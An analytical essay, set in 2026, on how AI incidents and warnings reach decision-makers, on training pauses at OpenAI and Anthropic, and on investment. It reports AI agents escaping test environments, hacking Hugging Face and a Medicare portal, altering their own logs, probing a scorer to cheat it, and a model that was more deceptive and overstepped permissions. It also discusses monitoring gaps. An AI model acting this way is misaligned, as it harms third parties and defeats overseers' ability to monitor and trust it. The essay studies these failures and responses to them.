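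Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as when car makers lend to drivers or aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. Kress told investors that Nvidia's risk was limited and that its chips were "fungible and durable", so other customers could use them if one partner failed. This defence is sound if the money to repay the supplier comes from outside the arrangement and someone else would want the goods after a default. A truck maker that takes back trucks from a bankrupt builder can sell them to a supermarket, but most companies that want large numbers of AI chips are in the same business as the customer that failed.

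While chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably find a new user for those of a single failed developer, but that would be much harder if demand fell across the industry. Most of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, where repayment is less certain than at Anthropic because OpenAI relies more on outside money. OpenAI's revenue covered only about 43 per cent of its operating costs in the third quarter, while Anthropic's revenue covers nearly all its costs.

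### Telling these causes from a safety response

The reported reasons for OpenAI's smaller funding round are about money rather than safety. Between September, when OpenAI set its higher target, and the end of October, technology shares fell, investors questioned OpenAI's revenue figures, and Anthropic prepared to sell a huge number of shares. Some investors may also have had safety concerns that they didn't mention, but the timing gives no particular reason to think so, because the July incident at Hugging Face was already public when OpenAI set the higher target.

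The fall in share prices on 5 November is harder to classify. Much of the opposition to data centres concerned electricity, water and local control, which have little to do with whether AI systems are dangerous. But some politicians wanted to pause AI itself, and Sanders warned that the industry was threatening humanity's future. If fear of AI helped them win, part of that day's fall should be counted as part of the safety loop, because investors were reacting to a higher chance of limits on training. We can't tell from share prices alone how large that part was.

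A fall in funding after an incident is evidence of a safety response only if other causes, such as interest rates and chip shortages, can't account for it. One test is to compare the developer involved with others facing the same conditions. Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses differ so much, a comparison between them would also need to account for how their funding was changing before the incident. The terms investors ask for may be more informative. An investor who doubts a company's revenue wants a lower price, while one who worries that its models are unsafe might also want a say in how it tests and releases them.

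## How long a harm takes to become a decision

Before a harm can slow training, someone has to detect it, trace it to an AI system and disclose it. Others have to believe the account, and it has to reach someone who can stop or shrink a training run. The total delay is the sum of the delays at these five steps, and some harms drop out at each one. If four out of five harms get through each step, about a third get through all five (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

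### Delays on record in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, beginning in April.

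*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main events of that attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert from two weeks earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates for Anthropic come from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

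The growth columns show how much METR's time horizons would grow over each interval if they doubled every four months or every two months. Four months is the usual estimate, and two is possible if AI research is speeding up.

| Incident | Interval | Days | Growth, 4-month doubling | Growth, 2-month doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal alert (27 June) to OpenAI tracing the attack (20 July) | 23 | 14% | 30% | Axios, Forlini |
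| | Height of the attack (from 11 July) to the victim's disclosure (16 July) | 5 | 3% | 6% | Forlini |
| | Height of the attack to OpenAI tracing it (20 July) | 9 | 5% | 11% | Forlini |
| | Height of the attack to the independent report (26 August) | 46 | 30% | 69% | Forlini |
| Medicare portal | Access (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | 54 | 36% | 85% | Information Age |
| | Internal record to email to the agency (10 September) | 29 | 18% | 39% | Information Age |
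| | Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it (19 September) | 9 | 5% | 11% | Information Age |
| Anthropic's tests | First breach (April) to detection (24 July) | 85 to 114 | 62% to 91% | 163% to 266% | Mexico Business News |
| | Detection to public disclosure (30 July) | 6 | 3% | 7% | Mexico Business News, Lowenstein Sandler |

Google confirmed around 19 September that its models had made breaches of their own in May. The delay was about four months, long enough for one doubling at the usual rate.

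In the Medicare case, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 83 of those days to tell the agency, including 54 to record the incident, and the government took the other 14 to tell the public. These counts use Australian dates. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives one more day because it counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.

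### Detection

Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day. The same search in May would presumably have found the April breach just as quickly, so the breach went unnoticed for about three months because nobody had looked for it.

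A small spot check would probably have missed these incidents anyway. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A random sample of 1 per cent of those runs would have had a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. The sample would have had to cover 11 per cent of the runs to have an even chance.

Victims can't be relied on to notice either. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed. Albanese said Australia would investigate why government systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

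OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents, with about 7,000 dedicated chips. That is about $180 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion, so a frontier developer can clearly afford this kind of search. But the reviewers are themselves AI models, and the search is only as good as their judgement. The agents may also have tampered with the records. In the Hugging Face case, METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions.

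Missed incidents can also produce more incidents. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models after they exploited flaws in their environment to finish a task. If the developer misses the exploit, the reward reinforces the behavior, and incidents become more frequent while the developer still believes there are none.

### Tracing and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and published an account within days, on 16 July, but it could not tell which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) raised two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model without restrictions. An official who acted on that account might have tried to stop criminals misusing AI, or to restrict open models, when the attack had come from a frontier developer's own test.

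Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had records of who carried it out, but neither company had connected the two. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI informed Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion began.

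OpenAI's first public explanation was also partly wrong. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. Storing test solutions more securely would address the first motive but not the second, which casts doubt on any result that an automatic scorer gives for such a model.

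This is a real argument for waiting. Kwon gave much the same reason for the late notice to Australia, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he added that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. The Hugging Face case supports that lesson, because the victim needed to know who was in its systems long before anyone could say why. A short early notice followed by a fuller account would warn those affected promptly and still leave time to establish the facts.

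The fuller account can have gaps too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so outsiders know about the May and June warnings only from OpenAI's own report. According to Forlini, that report also left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Without them, it is hard to judge how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the way staff set the task.

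Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. In September, news reports described another case of OpenAI's agents misbehaving on the public internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI had regarded the incident as a research finding because, unlike the Hugging Face attack, it had no security consequences for a third party. The company then called it "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

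OpenAI published its reporting framework on 16 September, with six reports. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Under the framework, incidents that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Incidents affecting third parties go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, so the public hears last about the incidents that have harmed someone outside the company. The slower track has a good security reason, since announcing a vulnerability before the victim has fixed it invites others to exploit it.

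OpenAI's 29 days were not unusual by the standards of ordinary data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports on an audit of Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal. The agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 71 per cent of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. Such delays are bad for the people whose data leaked, but stolen data doesn't become more capable in the meantime, whereas AI time horizons that double every four months grow by a third in 50 days.

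### Belief, and who can act on it

The most damaging failure in the Hugging Face case happened before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack reached its height, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

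With hindsight that was a mistake, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. How bad a mistake it was at the time depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If only one alert in 200 comes before a serious breach, a team that stops the test every time will stop 199 tests for nothing, and researchers under pressure to finish will soon ask it to stop fewer. But if stopping a test takes an afternoon and investigating a breach takes months, preventing one breach may well be worth 199 false alarms.

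The staff who received OpenAI's email to Australia had a different reason to doubt it. It went to a public inbox for security tips, which also attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday, began to validate it on the Monday, and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, 15 September. They then rated the incident "low" in impact.

The rating was reasonable for the portal, since nobody had found evidence that the agent saw patient records. But it measured only the damage to one website, and didn't reflect that an AI agent, asked to do ordinary research, had met repeated blocks and found a way round them. Services Australia's security staff checked the security hole, closed it and looked for further damage, as their jobs required. They didn't tell Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to care about the agent's behaviour.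 The institute heard on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told. By then the briefing papers described a minor security problem that might attract media attention.

None of the Australian recipients could have slowed OpenAI's training. Services Australia took the portal offline, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered a review. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These steps may lead to penalties, which could make OpenAI more careful, but they don't stop a training run. In the summer of 2026, the people who could stop one worked at the developers, so a warning from outside had to get back to the company it concerned. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work.

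### How long a law takes

Governments can give themselves the power to act on such signals, but doing so takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could fine those developers only from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. If time horizons doubled every seven months, as estimated for most of that period, they doubled about nine times before the Commission could issue fines. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The first postponement, of 16 months, is long enough for four doublings at the current rate.

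New York moved faster. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state, in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The period from introduction to effect is 22 months, more than half of it after the signing. That is enough time for five and a half doublings at four months each.

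Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Even if it took effect on 1 January, time horizons would have grown about threefold since the Medicare breach.

A law takes this long only once, however. When it is in force, the delay after each new incident depends on its deadlines. Under the RAISE Act, developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web. If a five-day rule had applied to the notice that OpenAI owed Services Australia, the email would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it arrived.

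Both reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before that. They may also discourage a company from looking, because it doesn't have to report what it hasn't found. Requiring developers to search for incidents, for example by reviewing every run in which a model could have reached the internet, would deal with this. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome.

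### Replacing a harm with a forecast

Testing a model before release can shorten the first part of the loop. Testers check whether the model could cause a particular kind of harm, in a setting where it can't actually cause it. If the test works, nobody has to be harmed first. The testers also don't have to trace the harm to a model, because they know which one they are running and are already watching it.

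People find it easier to dismiss a forecast than a harm. Before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved, were increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. The test had identified the right capability, but it took an actual attack to show people what it meant. OpenAI wrote that the attack implied such "theoretical capabilities" also applied to real-world systems.

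The harms of 2026 also show a limit of testing before release. All three incidents in the table happened while companies were testing models or using them internally. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards during the cybersecurity test to measure its models' full capabilities. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. To catch such cases, testing and monitoring have to begin when a model is first able to act on its own, and the test environment has to contain the model.

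### A model of what tests miss

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out how late tests discover a danger and how often they miss it entirely. They assume that all dangers lie on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and that each test checks for a particular level. They also assume that a test may miss a danger but never gives a false positive. A system's estimated danger is the highest level any test has found.

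Each part of the scale has a detection rate *r*, which is high where there are many good tests. Suppose a government wants to know when systems pass a threshold *y\**, and their true level of danger has reached *y*. The chance that the tests have missed the crossing is:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y\** to *y*

If the rate is constant, this is exp(−*r* × distance past the threshold). The further a system goes past the threshold, the more tests it can set off.

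In the paper's first example, the threshold is danger level 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. The average lag between crossing the threshold and detecting it is 0.5 steps with good tests and 1.5 steps with a detection rate a quarter as high. If each step were one doubling of time horizons and took four months, those lags would be two and six months.

The weaker tests still detect most crossings in the end. Their results correspond to a rate of 0.5, so by the time danger reaches 10, the chance of having missed the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8 per cent. Then Bova and colleagues suppose that evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, and the rate there drops to 0.1:

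P(miss) = exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = exp(−0.9) = 0.41

The chance of missing the crossing has risen to about 40 per cent. The average lag among detected crossings has fallen from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the crossings that the tests would have caught late are now missed and so don't count towards the average.

The delays measured in 2026 have the same bias. They include only incidents that someone eventually found, and the Medicare breach could easily have been missed. The typical harm probably takes longer to come to light than these incidents did, and some never do. Better detection could even raise the average measured delay for a while, as companies find old cases. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

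Market pressure lengthens the lag in two ways. Developers competing to release first spend less time on testing and less money on new tests. Faster progress also leaves evaluators less time to build tests for the next level of danger before systems reach it. In the simulation, investment in tests starts high and then falls quickly. The early tests keep the estimates accurate at first, which may convince people that they understand the danger. Systems then outgrow those tests just after crossing the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing collapses. Good results from an old set of tests are therefore weak evidence that the next model is safe.

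The fall in investment is an assumption of the simulation. Bova and colleagues base it on earlier models of technology races and on tentative evidence, such as the limited time that leading developers gave outside evaluators. They chose the numbers for illustration and say that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The assumption that there are no false alarms matters most here, because the staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had to decide whether an alert was false. Bova and colleagues list this problem separately as "motivated reasoning", in which people under a deadline dismiss an early warning and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. In that case the detection lag is short, but the developer still treats the system as safe.

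OpenAI's behaviour after July also differs from the simulation, in which investment in tests never recovers. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased", to a low double-digit percentage. Competition hadn't eased, so incidents can evidently push investment in safety back up. But the increase came only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI could reverse it once attention moves elsewhere.

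## When warnings slowed training

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping some of its training and spending more on alignment. It stopped training again in September, and Anthropic has put off its next large run until January 2027. The companies made these decisions themselves.

### OpenAI's summer pause

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Models often run code and use tools during RL, so they can break out of their environment much as the agents in the cybersecurity test did.

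Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

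OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August. Its evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, showed so much improvement in hacking that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability. The next day it published that conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

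OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It hasn't said when the hold began. A response to the attack could have started on 20 July at the earliest, and the run was still on hold on 18 August, so the hold lasted between 10 and 39 days. It is also unclear whether any chips stood idle, because OpenAI described the run as "planned" in August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" it. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold in September. Astra came out on 3 September, 45 days after OpenAI had traced the attack.

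There is no sign that OpenAI spent less on computing power during these weeks. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it began using more computing power for safety. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the agents it covers. This continuing demand could slow research a little even when nothing is on hold.

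### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused training, evaluation and other uses involving tools for all its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In June, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert about a larger breach, in which agents were moving through the company's network.

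During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

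OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough, and did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

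OpenAI kept releasing new models during the pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the week after 20 September. Pausing training mainly affects models that are still months from release, so OpenAI could keep selling models it had already finished.

Withholding a finished model has a more immediate cost. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its permitted task. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI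 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

The model had also become better at finishing long tasks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. The company therefore gave up a product launch and any revenue from it, but not the training behind the product.

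### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic paused some training in the summer too. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By then it had found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

The November delay was larger. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on the pace of AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei writes that the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its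 alignment. He also writes that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to the decision.

Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic moved technical staff into safety and security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards, and limited internal use of one while testing continued. It had still announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

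As of early December, OpenAI has been training its most capable models again for two months, while Anthropic's delay continues. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic hasn't reported that the delay reduced its spending, and it will owe most of its purchase commitments whether or not it trains a new model on time.

### How a test result is meant to stop training

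Company safety policies are supposed to make such decisions less dependent on how managers feel at the time. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The framework describes levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them without human help
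- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it has to apply the stronger safeguards and stop any work that doesn't meet them until it does. In August, about a day passed between the conclusion and the public announcement, compared with the 54 days OpenAI needed just to record the Medicare breach. The August response was faster partly because nobody had to find and trace a harm first.

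The framework had much less to do with the Hugging Face pause, which OpenAI's managers had to decide on without a threshold that required it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, as High, the level below Critical, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI's account of 1 September links the two-week pause to the attack. Forkast instead attributes the pause to OpenAI determining on 7 August that Astra had reached the Critical level, but OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until 1 September.

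Developers who set a threshold must also judge whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of trials, whereas Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in a set designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Whether 91.5 per cent is enough depends on how well the other safeguards catch the rest. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within its permissions, so OpenAI couldn't assume that one model's improvements would carry over to the next.

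These rules limit how a company trains, but not how much. If safeguards are ready after two weeks, training can resume then, however fast capability is growing. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could make future pauses shorter. The company is also rewriting the framework to cover training as well as release. It told reporters that the changes are part of a broader tightening of standards and not just a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

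A company can also weaken a threshold by changing what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

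The argument against a careful company stopping alone is that a less careful one may then build the dangerous system first. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with made-up odds. If the chance of things going well is 80 per cent with Anthropic in front and 60 per cent with anyone else in front, stopping alone lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid if those odds are right, but any developer that considers itself the safest can use it, and they can't all be correct.

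The condition would also rarely allow a pause. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so usually none of them has much of a lead. Anthropic postponed its training run anyway, which suggests that it is willing to give up some weeks even when no rule requires it.

### Slowing down together

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on 12 September. It called for *pacing*, or deliberately limiting capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

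Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed the same day that development needed to slow down. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Altman also promised to give outside evaluators early access. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the statements but said the companies had to push to make their commitments legally binding.

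As a result of the pledge about evaluators, METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn and published its findings in November. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is going too fast, but under a voluntary arrangement they can't make it slow down.

The White House accord has the same weakness. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor or a board committee might bring a warning to the people in charge sooner, but those people would still be free to continue training.

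When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to A News. Eleven days later he disclosed the six-week delay and a waiting period that Anthropic will adopt on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the difference is a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

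Burtsev's model of AI research gives an idea of how much the difference matters. Take the earlier example of a research loop with a strength of 1.3 and six-month trips. If a waiting period adds *w* days to each trip, an improvement can amplify itself at most at this rate:

annual growth = 1.3^(365 / (182.5 + *w*)) − 1

| Waiting period | Maximum growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 14 days | 63% |
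| 60 days | 48% |
| 90 days | 42% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference, and even a 90-day wait doesn't stop the acceleration. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. But the wait is also meant to give staff time to examine a model before it helps build the next one, and two weeks of checking may be much better than none.

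In his second essay, Amodei calls for laws that would bind everyone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Under his proposal, regulators could block training or deployment when a model reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

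### Large for a company, small against a year

These events can be read as evidence that safety warnings can slow training. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models twice in three months and gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. The Free Press Journal calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and Forkast describes the August hold as the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety. Anthropic acted without an incident forcing it to. Both companies risked losing customers, who move quickly to whichever company has the best model.

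The other reading is that the pauses were too short to matter much, and that the companies chose when to begin and end them. The estimates below show how far each pause would set back a company's capabilities if all progress stopped and the company never made up the lost time. They assume the usual rates of progress, 14 ECI points a year and a doubling of time horizons every four months.

| Decision | Length | ECI points postponed | Growth in time horizons postponed |
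|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, summer | 14 days | 0.5 | 8% |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest RL run | 10 to 39 days | 0.4 to 1.5 | 6% to 25% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 | 6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, if it ends after six weeks | 42 days | 1.6 | 27% |
| *A full year, for comparison* | 365 days | 14 | 700% |

The true effects are probably smaller, because much of the work continued and final training runs make up only a small part of a developer's research spending.

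Both readings can be right, because they compare the pauses with different things. Six weeks is about 12 per cent of a year, but half of a three-month lead over a rival. A delay can therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little to slow the growth of AI as a whole, particularly if its rivals keep training. The cases show that a warning can now reach someone who will stop a training run, and in September this happened quickly. But the safety loop requires the industry to train less in total than it otherwise would have, and the cases don't show that.

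### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Release dates are the easiest evidence to get. Suppose Anthropic's next model takes four months from the start of pretraining to release, and pretraining would have started in late November. The delay then moves the release from late March 2027 to early May, and a March release would mean that Anthropic had made up the time. But Anthropic hasn't published its original schedule, and a failed training run or a shortage of chips could also make a release late. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case because its planned release month, October, is known. If OpenAI releases a similarly capable model that passes the safety tests, the time since October will show how long the warning delayed OpenAI.

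Records of chip use would be stronger evidence. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The announcement of two new models in November is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it. Jacob Young replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. That makes an outright lie less likely, but Amodei could describe the delay accurately while Anthropic kept training as much as before on other models.

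An evaluator with an employee's access could settle this by comparing the total compute Anthropic used for training before and during the delay. If chips sat idle or served customers instead, the company gave up training, but if they moved from pretraining to RL, it mostly changed the order of its work. The same figures from OpenAI, Google and the other developers would show whether rivals had increased their training enough to offset any reduction.

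Contracts respond more slowly, but they show what a company expects to do in the long run. Ending its SpaceX contracts in 2027 wouldn't prove much by itself, because Anthropic already intends to replace that capacity. But if its total planned capacity fell while it could still raise money and sell all the capacity it had, that would be hard to explain except as a decision to train less. No such fall has happened so far.

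How a pause ends is also evidence of what determined its length. OpenAI resumed training in October based on its own assessment of its repairs. If a company waited past its planned restart date until outsiders had confirmed that its safeguards worked, that would be good evidence that safety, not the schedule, determined the length. Anthropic faces that choice in January. Starting on time would fit either explanation, since the safeguards might be ready, but extending the pause while a rival was releasing a better model would be hard to dismiss as convenient.

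## Whether warnings repel money or attract it

In the four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it postponed its stock market listing. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations, completed the largest listing on record. The two cases offer some support for opposite views about whether danger repels investors or attracts them.

### Four ways danger can bring in money

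An AI agent that can break into a well-defended company can probably do a lot of useful work too, so an investor may treat news of a break-in as a good test result. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of exploiting this through "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing their danger. The Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) makes a milder version of the argument, describing AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

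Anthropic's listing is the largest case that fits the idea that warnings attract money. The company disclosed its models' break-ins in July and raised $107.3 billion in November. Altimeter Capital alone asked for $5 billion of the shares, the largest request in the firm's 20-year history, according to WGCU. But Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. Customers were already paying Anthropic at a rate of $81 billion a year, which was much better evidence for his view than an accident in a test. Investors learned little new about capability from the break-ins, and rather more about possible lawsuits.

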